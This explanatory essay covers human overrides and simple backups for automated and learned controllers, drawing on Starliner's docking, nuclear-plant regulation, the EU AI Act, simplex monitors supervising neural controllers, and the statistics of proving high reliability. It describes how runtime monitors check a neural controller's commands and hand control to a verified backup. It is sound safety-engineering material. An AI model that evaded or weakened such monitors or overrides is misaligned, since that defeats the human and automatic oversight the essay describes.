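Flight controllers in Houston wanted to reset the failed thrusters, and Wilmore had to take his hands off the controls while they did it. He waited until the capsule seemed stable enough. The controllers then overrode the flight computer and fired the thrusters it had turned off, and two worked again. A fifth thruster failed soon afterwards. After a second reset, only one was still out, and Wilmore handed control back to the computer, which completed the docking.

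NASA's investigators later concluded that the crew and controllers had chosen well. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigation report found that Starliner could not have docked until some thrusters recovered. Backing away for another attempt, or returning to Earth immediately, could have worsened the thruster problems and put the crew at greater risk.

According to the findings reproduced in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026), manual piloting did not specifically contribute to the thruster problems, which answers the objection that it might have overworked the thrusters. The spacecraft's automatic fault protection shut down five thrusters. The probable causes of the problems were propellant turning partly to vapour, deformed Teflon parts that restricted the flow in valves, and the demands of the control system's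 firing commands.

The fault protection switched off any thruster that performed badly, which makes sense for a single thruster. But after it had switched off several in turn, the crew could not move forward. Four of the five worked again after the resets, so a poorly performing thruster was evidently better than none. This is good evidence that people need to be able to overrule a safeguard that is working as designed.

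The most important override came from the ground, though. Wilmore's controls let him hold the capsule near the station, but they could not restart a thruster that the computer had shut down. Williams also recalled that the system would have aborted the approach automatically if Starliner had turned much further away from the station. Besides manual flying, the crew needed a remote reset and permission to break a flight rule.

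Wilmore was also unusually well prepared. He had flown the Space Shuttle, helped develop Starliner's manual approach procedures, and practised them in a simulator on Saturday mornings with one of the flight controllers. They had never rehearsed the loss of four thrusters pointing the same way. His success suggests that a skilled pilot can cope with an unforeseen failure, but it is little evidence of how an operator would cope after years of watching a screen without touching the controls.

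One operator was reluctant to hand control back to the automated system because he feared he might not be able to regain it. Designers therefore have to consider whether an operator can switch to manual control more than once. An operator who doubts this may keep flying by hand longer than is wise.

In February 2026, NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, because of the loss of manoeuvrability and the cost. The investigators made 61 recommendations (Spaceflight Now, *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight*, 2026) and blamed management as well as hardware. NASA had launched the crew without resolving known doubts about whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. Better testing might have made the manual flying unnecessary. Starliner's next flight, without a crew, is due in January 2027 (Emily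 B, *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, 2026). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) attributes the delay of crewed flights until 2028 to further safety redesigns.

### Manual controls in American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reached a similar position because of common-cause failures in software. In 1993, it adopted a four-part policy on the problem. The fourth part called for displays and manual controls in the main control room that were independent of, and diverse from, the safety computers. These would let operators start critical safety functions themselves and check whether they were working.

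The NRC's staff had wanted to go further, proposing that the manual controls be hardwired and "safety-grade", meaning built to the strict quality rules for safety equipment. The commissioners removed "safety-grade" and treated hardwiring as general guidance, to be applied case by case where practical. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' letter on *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022) describes this history.

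Manual controls may therefore run through digital equipment, as long as they are unlikely to fail for the same reason as the main system. This gives designers more freedom, but it also adds to what they have to prove. A software error cannot disable a switch wired directly to a pump's electrical supply. If the switch sends its signal through a second computer, designers have to show that the two computers don't share a vulnerable component, a piece of code or a mistaken specification. The Advisory Committee, the NRC's panel of expert advisers, regards manual backup that does not depend on software as an important principle for shutting down a reactor. It points out that a processor can lock up without showing any sign of failure. British regulators who reviewed the EPR reactor also wanted a backup without computers.

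In May 2023 the commissioners revised the policy to let applicants make more use of risk calculations. The NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023) keeps the requirement for independent and diverse manual controls, with two changes. The controls must now cover "risk-informed critical safety functions", so an analysis of the plant's risks helps determine which functions they must cover. An applicant may also propose a different approach if the plant's design has "a commensurate level of safety". *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), the memo that put the new policy into effect, confirms that the manual controls still do not have to be hardwired.

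Allowing a different approach is reasonable for some designs. Manual controls might add little to a reactor that would shut down and cool itself for days without pumps or human action. But the applicant has to justify leaving them out with an analysis of the plant, such as a calculation showing low risk, and one reason for having manual controls is that the analysis may be wrong.

The same manual controls can serve as the backup that another part of the policy requires. If a common-cause failure would pose a significant risk, and the applicant cannot show that other measures address it, the plant must have a diverse way to perform the safety function or a suitable substitute. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* accepts either automatic or manual operation if it happens "within an acceptable timeframe". An applicant that relies on operators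 must therefore show that they can act in time.

### European law and guidance on industrial AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also requires human authority over many learned controllers. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Cars and civil aircraft are mostly exempt from these duties because they have their own safety laws.

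Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and intervene in its operation. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Under the article, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

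Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. It therefore does not require every provider to have a backup, whereas Article 14 makes human oversight compulsory.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law postponed their original start date of August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists directly, such as the control of utilities, and the later one is for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

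The stop procedure in Article 14 is easiest to provide where a safe state exists. An operator can stop a learned controller that adjusts the pumps at a waterworks, but the town still needs water, so a conventional controller or a member of staff who knows the settings has to take over. The operator has legal authority to stop the AI, but using that authority is sensible only if a working alternative is available.

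Guidance from security agencies deals with that problem more directly. In December 2025 the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. The agencies advise owners to keep people involved in safety decisions and to build in fail-safes so that a fault in the AI does not disrupt essential operations. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need if it failed. Unlike the AI Act, the guidance is voluntary.

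### Flights with one pilot at the controls

Airliners already give pilots broad authority, although Airbus and Boeing differ on whether a pilot may exceed the flight computer's limits. A more recent dispute is over how many pilots to have. Under one proposal, a single pilot would fly the cruise part of a long flight while the other rested outside the cockpit. A more radical version would have only one pilot on board.

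The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that flights with one pilot at the controls in cruise would be as safe as flights with two. The researchers' concerns included a pilot falling ill or asleep, the loss of cross-checking between two people, the grogginess of a resting pilot who has to take over suddenly, and toilet visits that leave the cockpit empty.

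Airbus and Dassault had both explored operations of this kind. Supporters argue that more capable automation could cover for a lone pilot in cruise, and that airlines could carry fewer relief pilots on long flights. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes any reduction in crew and considers the second pilot an essential safeguard. Airlines would save money and pilots would lose jobs, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. After the study, EASA turned to "smart cockpit" technology that might make two-pilot flights safer.

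The study's result only partly supports human authority. It suggests that a person with the final say may also need a backup, since a lone pilot can fall ill or misread an instrument without anyone noticing. It does not show that two pilots make better decisions than a future automatic system would. Those who wanted to remove a pilot had the burden of proof, and they could not meet it with today's cockpits.

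### Whether a person can act in time

A law can give someone the right to intervene without giving them time to do it. An override prevents harm only if:

time until harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to respond

Suppose a car will hit a barrier in two seconds, and its passenger needs three seconds to look up, understand the danger and reach for a control. The passenger cannot prevent the crash, whatever the law says and however well the control works. If the car instead has a fault that will become dangerous in ten minutes, the same passenger has plenty of time to intervene.

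Starliner is a favourable case partly because the capsule was close to the station and moving slowly relative to it, so Wilmore had time to consider his options and wait for help from the ground. A launch allows much less time. NASA requires the spacecraft to start an abort automatically when it detects that the rocket is about to fail catastrophically, because a human decision could come too late. The crew and ground controllers must also be able to start an abort themselves, since they will probably have information that the automatic system lacks and can act when it misses a failure.

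Under Sizewell B's 30-minute rule, the automatic system handles the first half-hour after a fault. Designers who want to count an operator's action as a safety measure need evidence of how quickly operators respond and how often they choose the wrong action.

NASA's rules let the crew overrule a spacecraft's automation, but the automation must still protect them if they make a mistake or don't respond. The spacecraft has to survive at least one accidental command from an operator, even when one of its systems has already failed. *HR-39*, NASA's guidance for software engineers on a related rule, also requires functions that keep the crew alive to continue without help from the crew or the ground, because the astronauts may be absent or incapacitated.

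## The case for a simple automatic backup

An automatic backup can act within a tenth of a second, before a passenger has looked up. It also makes a mistaken estimate of the main controller's reliability less dangerous. If the controller in the earlier pedal example made a crash-causing error every 100,000 hours instead of the estimated 10 million, a separate automatic system that caught 999 of every 1,000 errors would still limit crashes to one every 100 million hours.

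People who favour this approach want a complex controller for everyday work, because it performs better, and a much simpler system as the last resort. The backup only has to bring the machine to safety, not drive smoothly or save energy, so engineers can keep it small enough to test thoroughly and sometimes to prove correct. The assumption that this arrangement will catch 999 errors in 1,000 is still a strong one, because something has to detect each error in time to respond, and the backup must not fail for the same reason as the main controller.

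### The British review of the EPR

The EPR is a large pressurised-water reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA submitted for approval in Britain. Its protection relied on two computer platforms. Teleperm XS ran the main protection system, and Siemens' SPPA-T2000 ran both the backup and the plant's everyday controls. The companies claimed a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for the core processing on Teleperm XS and 10⁻⁴ on SPPA-T2000, which gives 10⁻⁹ for the pair if their failures are independent.

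The British regulator did not accept these figures. In 2009, the Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* predicted that the claims for the two platforms would "prove very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The claim for the first platform was ten times stronger than the usual limit for software, 10⁻⁴, and the claim for the second was exactly at that limit. Advice to the French regulator also supported the limit. The same company had originally developed both platforms, and as far as the British regulator knew, SPPA-T2000 did not follow the nuclear industry's standards for protection systems.

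EDF and AREVA then tried less demanding reliability figures in their risk calculations, and the estimated risk rose close to, or above, the basic levels that the regulator uses to judge a plant. The plant's safety margin had depended on claims that nobody could confirm, so the companies could not adopt a more believable figure for the software without changing the design.

The regulator also objected that less important systems could send signals to the main protection system, so a fault in one of them might interfere with a shutdown. British practice normally allows signals to travel only from the protection system to less important ones. Neither the main control room nor the remote shutdown station had manual controls or displays in Class 1, the highest of three safety classes. An operator shutting the reactor down by hand would apparently have had to use a Class 3 system.

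In April 2009, the regulator raised a formal "regulatory issue", which could have prevented approval, and suggested a hardware backup to resolve it. The companies could hardly argue that this was impractical, because the designs of Olkiluoto 3 (another EPR, in Finland), Sizewell B and the AP1000 (an American reactor type) all included one.

They agreed to add one, and to claim less for the computers.

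| System | Original pfd claim | Revised pfd claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection system (Teleperm XS) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Second computer platform (SPPA-T2000) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised safety system | None | 10⁻³ |
| All systems together, if failures are independent | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

Multiplying the claims gives the same pfd for both designs, but the revised design is much less sensitive to a shared fault in the computers. Suppose that 1% of the main system's failures also disable the second platform. The original design's pfd would then rise a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷. The revised design's pfd would only double, to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, as long as the non-computerised system was independent of both platforms.

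The new system acts automatically when two of its four channels agree. After the first 30 minutes of an accident, operators can also use it through manual controls wired directly to the switchgear that powers the plant's equipment. EDF and AREVA made communication from the main protection system one-way, with any exceptions to be justified case by case, and added Class 1 displays and manual controls. By demanding a simple backup, the regulator therefore also gave operators better ways to intervene.

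The new system used different technology but could still depend on the same equipment as the others. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) found that the main system and both of its backups could receive sensor readings through the same signal-processing equipment, some of which contained computers. A fault in that equipment could have deprived all three systems of the readings they needed. In response, the companies proposed different signal-processing equipment and different modules for passing commands to pumps and valves.

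They also planned 50,000 tests of the main protection system. For 46,500 of these, engineers would run a statistical sample of simulated demands on one of its four divisions. A system with a true pfd of 10⁻⁴ would have only about a 1% chance of passing all 46,500, so doing so would be good evidence for the reduced claim. Equally good evidence for the original 10⁻⁵ would have required about ten times as many tests.

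By March 2013, the Office for Nuclear Regulation was satisfied with the companies' answers and considered the reactor's control systems suitable for construction in Britain. It left many details for later, because the companies had not finished the design. The review is therefore better evidence of what a regulator would accept on paper than of how well the new backup works.

### Sizewell B and the Rolls-Royce reactor

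Sizewell B had already combined software with hard-wired equipment. According to the Health and Safety Executive, its owner claimed a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for the software-based system alone and 10⁻⁷ for the two systems together against the most frequent faults. The combined figure is the product of the 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ requirements that Littlewood and colleagues reported, which suggests that the designers claimed less reliability for the software when they relied on both systems. EDF and AREVA had originally claimed a failure probability for two computer platforms that was a hundred times lower than Sizewell B's owner claimed for a computer system and a hard-wired one.

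Rolls-Royce has gone further with its 470-megawatt small modular reactor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024) describes a hardwired Class 1 protection system with a target pfd of 10⁻⁴ and a computerised Class 2 system with a target of 10⁻³. If they fail independently, the combined figure is again 10⁻⁷. Despite its less strict target, the computerised system will sometimes act first, because it can shut the plant down in a way that makes it easier to restart.

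This division of work is sensible because the software helps the plant return to service after a fault, and a simpler system can still shut the reactor down if the software fails. The simpler system's owner also has less to prove. A hardwired system offers some protection against sabotage because it has no program for an attacker to change. The regulator called this part of the design an "exemplar".

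A pfd of 10⁻³ is better than the regulator would initially expect from a Class 2 computer system, so Rolls-Royce will need stronger evidence than usual. The company also plans to use the same hardwired technology for the system that would manage a severe accident, and the regulator intends to examine whether one fault could disable both systems. As of July 2024, Rolls-Royce had not chosen the equipment for any of these systems.

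### How a simplex controller works

A reactor's protection system can wait until a temperature or pressure reaches a limit before shutting the plant down. But a moving vehicle's safe limit changes with its speed and surroundings, and a backup that takes over too late may be unable to prevent a crash.

The simplex architecture deals with this by checking the complex controller's commands before the machine carries them out. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the original design. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, explain how it works:

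1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as accelerating or turning.
2. A monitor works out where that command could take the machine before the next check.
3. The monitor compares the result with the recoverable region, which contains every state from which a simple, verified controller can keep the machine safe.
4. If the machine would stay in the recoverable region, the command goes ahead. If it would leave, the monitor rejects the command and gives control to the simple controller.

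The monitor checks only whether the simple controller could still rescue the machine after a command from the complex controller. If it could, the monitor lets the command through, even if the command is a bad one and regardless of how the complex controller chose it. Engineers therefore have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller are safe, but not the complex controller.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling towards an obstacle at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration:

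10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m

The monitor has to switch earlier than that, because it checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the complex controller might accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in the meantime. In the worst case, the vehicle travels another 1.01 m before the next check and reaches 10.2 m/s. It then needs 10.4 m to stop:

1.01 + 10.2² / (2 × 5) ≈ 11.4 m

The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller while at least 11.4 m remain. If the obstacle is 11.5 m away, the monitor can allow one more command. Even if that command is full acceleration, the vehicle will be 10.49 m from the obstacle at the next check, and the simple controller can stop it with about 9 cm to spare.

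A monitor that checks less often has to switch to the backup farther from an obstacle. With half a second between checks, the vehicle could travel 5.25 m and reach 11 m/s before the next one, so the monitor would have to switch at about 17.4 m. In a crowded street, the extra 6 m could make the vehicle stop for obstacles that it would otherwise have avoided.

The calculation also depends on the road. If rain has halved the braking force and the monitor still calculates for a dry surface, the vehicle in the first example could hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s, even though every part of the system worked as designed. A proof that the simple controller is safe applies only to the conditions in the proof, so engineers have to either assume poor brakes and poor grip or measure the actual braking and grip. Phan and colleagues left the case of a machine that behaves differently from its model to future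 work.

### Handing control back

In the original simplex design, the simple controller kept control until someone manually re-enabled the complex one. That is safe, but a delivery robot that brakes to a stop cannot finish its delivery until someone intervenes.

In Phan and colleagues' version, the complex controller is a neural network that can regain control automatically. While the simple controller runs the machine, the network keeps producing commands, which the machine does not carry out. A simulation predicts what each command would have done. The system then retrains the network, penalising commands that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region and rewarding safe ones that perform well.

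Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover that had to reach a target without hitting any of 12 obstacles. The simple controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs, or about 4.6%. They then compared how the network ran without a backup before and after retraining, using the same 1,000 starting points.

| Result in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
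| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

The retraining took about 71,000 updates. Continuing the network's original training for another 3 million samples helped less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover met.

A second simulation involved an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The simple controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

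These are good results, but they come from simulations in which the monitor had an accurate model of the machine. The rover also met the same obstacles in training and testing. Even the final network proposed an unrecoverable command in eight runs out of 1,000, so retraining did not remove the need for a backup.

The artificial pancreas also shows how limited a simple backup can be. The backup can only switch off the insulin pump, and nothing in the system can remove insulin that the patient has already received. The monitor therefore has to predict the effect of a dose before the pump delivers it. Switching the pump off prevents a further overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes cannot safely go without insulin for long, so someone or something has to restore normal treatment.

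### Giving the backup the stricter standard

Aviation has a formal way to put more trust in a simple backup than in a complex controller. Its development assurance levels, which run from A (the most rigorous) to E, govern how carefully developers specify, check and test a system. These levels are separate from the system's numerical failure target. Under existing guidance, developers can build a main system to level A and an independent backup to level C.

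Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, consider reversing this for learned controllers. The learned main system would meet level C, and a conventional backup would meet level A. If a separate monitor triggers the switch to the backup, it would also have to meet level A. They consider this arrangement because engineers have no broadly accepted way to measure the failure rate of a learned component, so they can rarely justify using one alone where safety requirements are more than minimal.

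Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that this kind of monitoring works in aviation, but they see serious obstacles to using it with learned controllers. Under current rules, the learned system would still have to reach level C, which may not be possible. The monitor would have to correctly detect all of the learned system's failures in every operating condition. It would also have to keep working whatever the learned system did, which looks more achievable because designers can isolate the two systems.

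How hard it is to detect a failure depends on the task. In the braking example, the monitor needs only the vehicle's speed and its distance from the obstacle. But if a learned camera system has missed a pedestrian, a monitor that relies on its output will calculate the stopping distance to the wrong object and report that it is safe. A separate radar might detect the pedestrian, although designers tend to give the main system the better sensors. Engineers can also build a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images, but many such monitors are also learned, so they would need the same assurance that the main system could not provide.

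The case for a simple backup is strongest where a few reliable measurements can reveal the danger. Temperature and pressure often do this in an industrial plant. Recognising a child behind a parked car is much harder, and a monitor that could do it reliably might be as complex as the controller it was checking.

Retraining in service creates another problem. Under the simplex argument, the complex controller can change because safety depends on the monitor and the backup. But Level C requires evidence about the controller itself, and that evidence may no longer apply after retraining. An aircraft maker might have to retrain the network on the ground and reassess it before using the new version.

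Researchers are trying similar arrangements on heavy machinery. In *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, Heydari Shahna (2025) combined a neural controller with a robust adaptive one, whose stability engineers can analyse mathematically. He placed both under two safety layers with different authority and tested the system on a wheeled machine about four metres long as it followed circular and S-shaped paths. Although his own results are still experimental, he argues that industry will want guarantees from control theory, not just impressive demonstrations, before it trusts AI with such machines.

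### Learned controllers in service

The best-known industrial example is the cooling of Google's data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind introduced a system that recommended cooling settings, and staff decided whether to use them. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the AI would control the cooling directly. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that it was already doing so at several sites.

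According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), the controller collects data from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of different cooling settings and chooses the ones that should use the least energy within safety limits.

Google added conventional safeguards to the AI. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It checked the rest against safety limits in the cloud, and the data centre's local control system checked them again. 9to5Google reported that operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its existing rules and heuristics. The human override therefore switched the plant to a conventional backup, so the operator did not have to run the cooling by hand.

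DataCenterNews Asia's *Google reveals AI system taking charge its data centres* adds that Google restricted what the AI could optimise, to protect safety and reliability. The restricted system still produced useful savings. Over nine months, its improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%, according to 9to5Google. Google published these savings but not how often the conventional rules had to take over, so we can learn little from its results about how much the system depended on its backup.

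Later results were more modest. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live tests that DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building equipment, ran at two commercial sites. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding good results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the tests as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because the controller may instead have used a learned model to predict the results of each setting. This distinction matters little for a backup, because in both cases the controller's behaviour depends on training data and engineers cannot check it as they would a short list of rules.

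A more recent example comes from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the Proton Synchrotron prepares beams for the Large Hadron Collider. Its operators now use reinforcement learning to correct errors in the beam's phase and voltage settings. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) describes the deployed system as ready for production and "most effective". The developers trained separate controllers for phase and voltage, which made each easier to develop and avoided unnecessary changes to the hardware when only one type of error was present.

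The CERN developers also acknowledge that learned controllers may need retraining when the accelerator's conditions change, which is less of a burden with simpler controllers. They suggest that finding a less complex method that works with any accelerator settings, perhaps classical control, may be better in the long run. The simple controller would then replace the learned one altogether, so nobody would need a special architecture to supervise the learned one.

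Another accelerator test gives a little evidence on how often conventional safeguards intervene. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland let a learned controller tune Injector 2, a high-power cyclotron. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning* (2025) reports that the controller restored the best beam conditions in fewer than five steps at every current level without triggering the interlocks, the automatic safeguards that keep a machine from operating unsafely. This is encouraging, but it comes from a demonstration, not years of service. The controller corrected gradual drift and small disturbances over seconds to hours. It did not have to recover quickly from a major hardware failure, when a backup would matter most.

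### When the monitor is too cautious

The main practical objection to this approach is that a cautious monitor will take over when nothing is wrong. Suppose a vehicle's monitor makes ten checks a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, or about every 28 hours. If each false alarm stops the vehicle for ten minutes, availability is only 99.4%. To reach 99.9%, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to about one in 6 million checks.

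Frequent switching can also reduce safety when the backup has to keep a machine running. Suppose an aircraft's backup mishandles one takeover in 1,000. If it takes over once a year, it will mishandle one about every 1,000 years on average. If an oversensitive monitor triggers it every day, it will mishandle one about every three years. Fenn and colleagues therefore want designers to consider how often the backup will be in control before deciding how good it has to be. A basic system that can barely get an aircraft home may be adequate for a rare emergency, but not for controlling part of every flight.

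One reply is to return control sooner. If the vehicle could resume after ten seconds instead of ten minutes, the same false alarms would leave it with 99.99% availability. But control could then pass back and forth between the two controllers, so Phan and colleagues make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. When their rover is at full speed, the simple controller takes over if the next command would bring an obstacle within 41 cm, and the neural network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 81 cm away. For the artificial pancreas, the monitor simulates the next ten time steps and returns control only if the simulation shows no further takeover in that time.

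Designers can also make each takeover less disruptive. A vehicle's backup could slow down and stay in its lane instead of braking as hard as possible, although a more capable backup is harder to verify. Rolls-Royce's computerised protection system also reduces disruption by making the reactor easier to restart. Its designers have set a target of no more than one spurious failure in 1,000 years.

Another option is to let the monitor accept smaller safety margins when the situation seems less risky. Researchers have proposed this for self-driving cars, which would perform worse if they always assumed the worst. Fenn and colleagues consider it unlikely to be acceptable for critical aviation systems. Safety margins exist partly to cover conditions nobody foresaw, and a controller may be wrong about how risky its situation is. They also warn that small reductions in different parts of the aviation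 system can accumulate until the whole system is much less safe than people believe.

Faster checks and better measurements of speed, distance and grip are safer ways to reduce false alarms, because they reduce the uncertainty the monitor must allow for. If neither is possible, the owner of a machine that can stop safely may have to accept some lost service, such as a few late orders from a warehouse robot.

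## Whether very high reliability can be shown in advance

If engineers could confirm, before a controller entered service, that it would fail less than once in a billion hours, there would be little reason to give it a backup. People who want to remove manual controls tend to assume engineers can come close enough to confirming this, while those who want a human or a simple automatic system in reserve doubt it. Both can be right about different machines, because the answer depends on how strict the target is, how quickly engineers can test the system, and how closely the tests resemble real use.

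### How much testing a target requires

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that it gets through T hours of testing without a failure is e^(−rT). If engineers make T long enough that this chance is only 5%, a controller that bad would fail the test 19 times out of 20. When a controller passes, they can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its true rate is below r. For any confidence level C, the time they need is:

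T = ln(1/(1 − C)) / r

At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(20), or about 3, so the test has to last about three times as long as the average time between failures that the engineers want to claim. The same rule works for a protection system if they count demands instead of hours.

| Target | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| pfd of 10⁻² | 300 demands |
| pfd of 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 demands |
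| 10⁻⁶ failures per hour | 3 million hours, or 342 years |
| 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

Running a thousand copies at once would cut the last figure to 342 years. One failure during the test raises the multiple from 3 to about 4.7, assuming the engineers leave the fault in place. If they correct it, they have a different program and must restart the test.

A reactor's shutdown system is much easier to test than an aircraft's flight computer. Engineers can simulate an emergency, see whether the system responds and reset it. At one test a minute, 30,000 tests would take about three weeks. A flight computer has to work continuously, so testing it for an hour of flight takes about an hour.

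### Why debugging does not get there

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic case that such low failure rates cannot feasibly be measured. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a rate ten times lower than aviation's usual limit. Engineers testing 10,000 copies would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Budgets for this kind of equipment seldom allow more than ten copies, and with ten the average wait is about 114,000 years.

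Engineers can track how quickly a program improves as they remove its faults and project the trend forward, but the projections show that reaching very high reliability would take impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli made such projections using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on 0.08% after its sixth. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, the testing time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

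They found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only about 1.3 years. Flight controls need ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Later faults take longer to find, and correcting them removes less risk. In one command and control system, the testing time up to the 40th failure was 22 times the program's estimated average time between failures, and up to the 130th it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

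A correction can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how much worse that fault might be. The only direct way to regain confidence is to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure.

### What a perfect record predicts

A long record without failures is reassuring, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that it supports a surprisingly modest prediction. Suppose engineers begin with no view about the failure rate and treat every value as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is:

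T / (T + t)

A controller that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour amounts to a one in 100 million chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and showing that a controller meets it would take a billion hours of running without failure.

An engineer who starts out believing that the controller is very reliable can reach the same conclusion with less testing. But if the tests last only 1,000 hours and the claim covers a billion hours, nearly all the confidence must come from the initial belief. The claim then depends on the evidence for that belief, such as a mathematical proof or the record of similar systems.

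### Adding a second system

The earlier calculations suggest that adding a backup could get around this problem. A main controller with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a backup with a pfd of 10⁻³ would together meet 10⁻⁹ per hour if they failed independently. Engineers could support those two figures with 3 million hours and 3,000 demands, a thousandth of the testing a single controller would need.

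Engineers who rely on a backup still have to show that it fails independently of the main system. To confirm by observation that the backup copes with 999 of every 1,000 real failures of the main system, they would have to watch about 3,000 such failures without seeing the backup fail. If the main system fails once per million hours, that would take 3 billion hours, about as long as testing the combined system directly for a rate of one failure per billion hours.

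Butler and Finelli therefore reject claims of extreme reliability for separately written programs that back each other up, because no feasible experiment could confirm that the programs fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues likewise advised British nuclear regulators that claims based on complete independence between different programs "are not believable".

The case for independence is stronger for a simple hardwired backup, but it rests on the backup's design, and testing can support only part of it. It also depends more on the backup being simple than on it having no software. Littlewood and Strigini warn that hardware built to do an equally complicated job can also contain design faults and may be just as hard to validate.

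### Britain's limit on software claims

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reflects these doubts in its guidance for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), which keeps the limit of 10⁻⁴ for any single computerised safety system. Without a robust justification, the owner can claim no better than about 0.3, which means assuming the system will fail on about three demands in ten.

Owners who want to claim higher reliability have to show that the developers worked to a high standard from the specification onwards and tested thoroughly. People independent of the supplier must then examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. If they find many faults, the owner has to correct them and also go back through the development process to see whether similar mistakes occurred elsewhere.

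ONR strongly recommends statistical testing as well. It expects about 46,000 failure-free tests for 99% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴, close to the number planned for the EPR. About 7,000 are enough for 50% confidence. Both figures follow from the testing rule. Inspectors want high confidence when they judge the system itself. The 50% level can be appropriate in a risk model of the whole plant, where most of the other figures are best estimates and one very cautious figure could distort the result.

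For a shutdown system, making the tests realistic is harder than running enough of them. At one a minute, engineers could complete the 300,000 tests needed for a pfd of 10⁻⁵ in about seven months. But ONR also requires them to select the tests at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand occurs in service. If one real emergency in 10,000 is of a kind that nobody thought to simulate, and the system always fails on it, the system's pfd is at least 10⁻⁴, however many simulated tests it passes.

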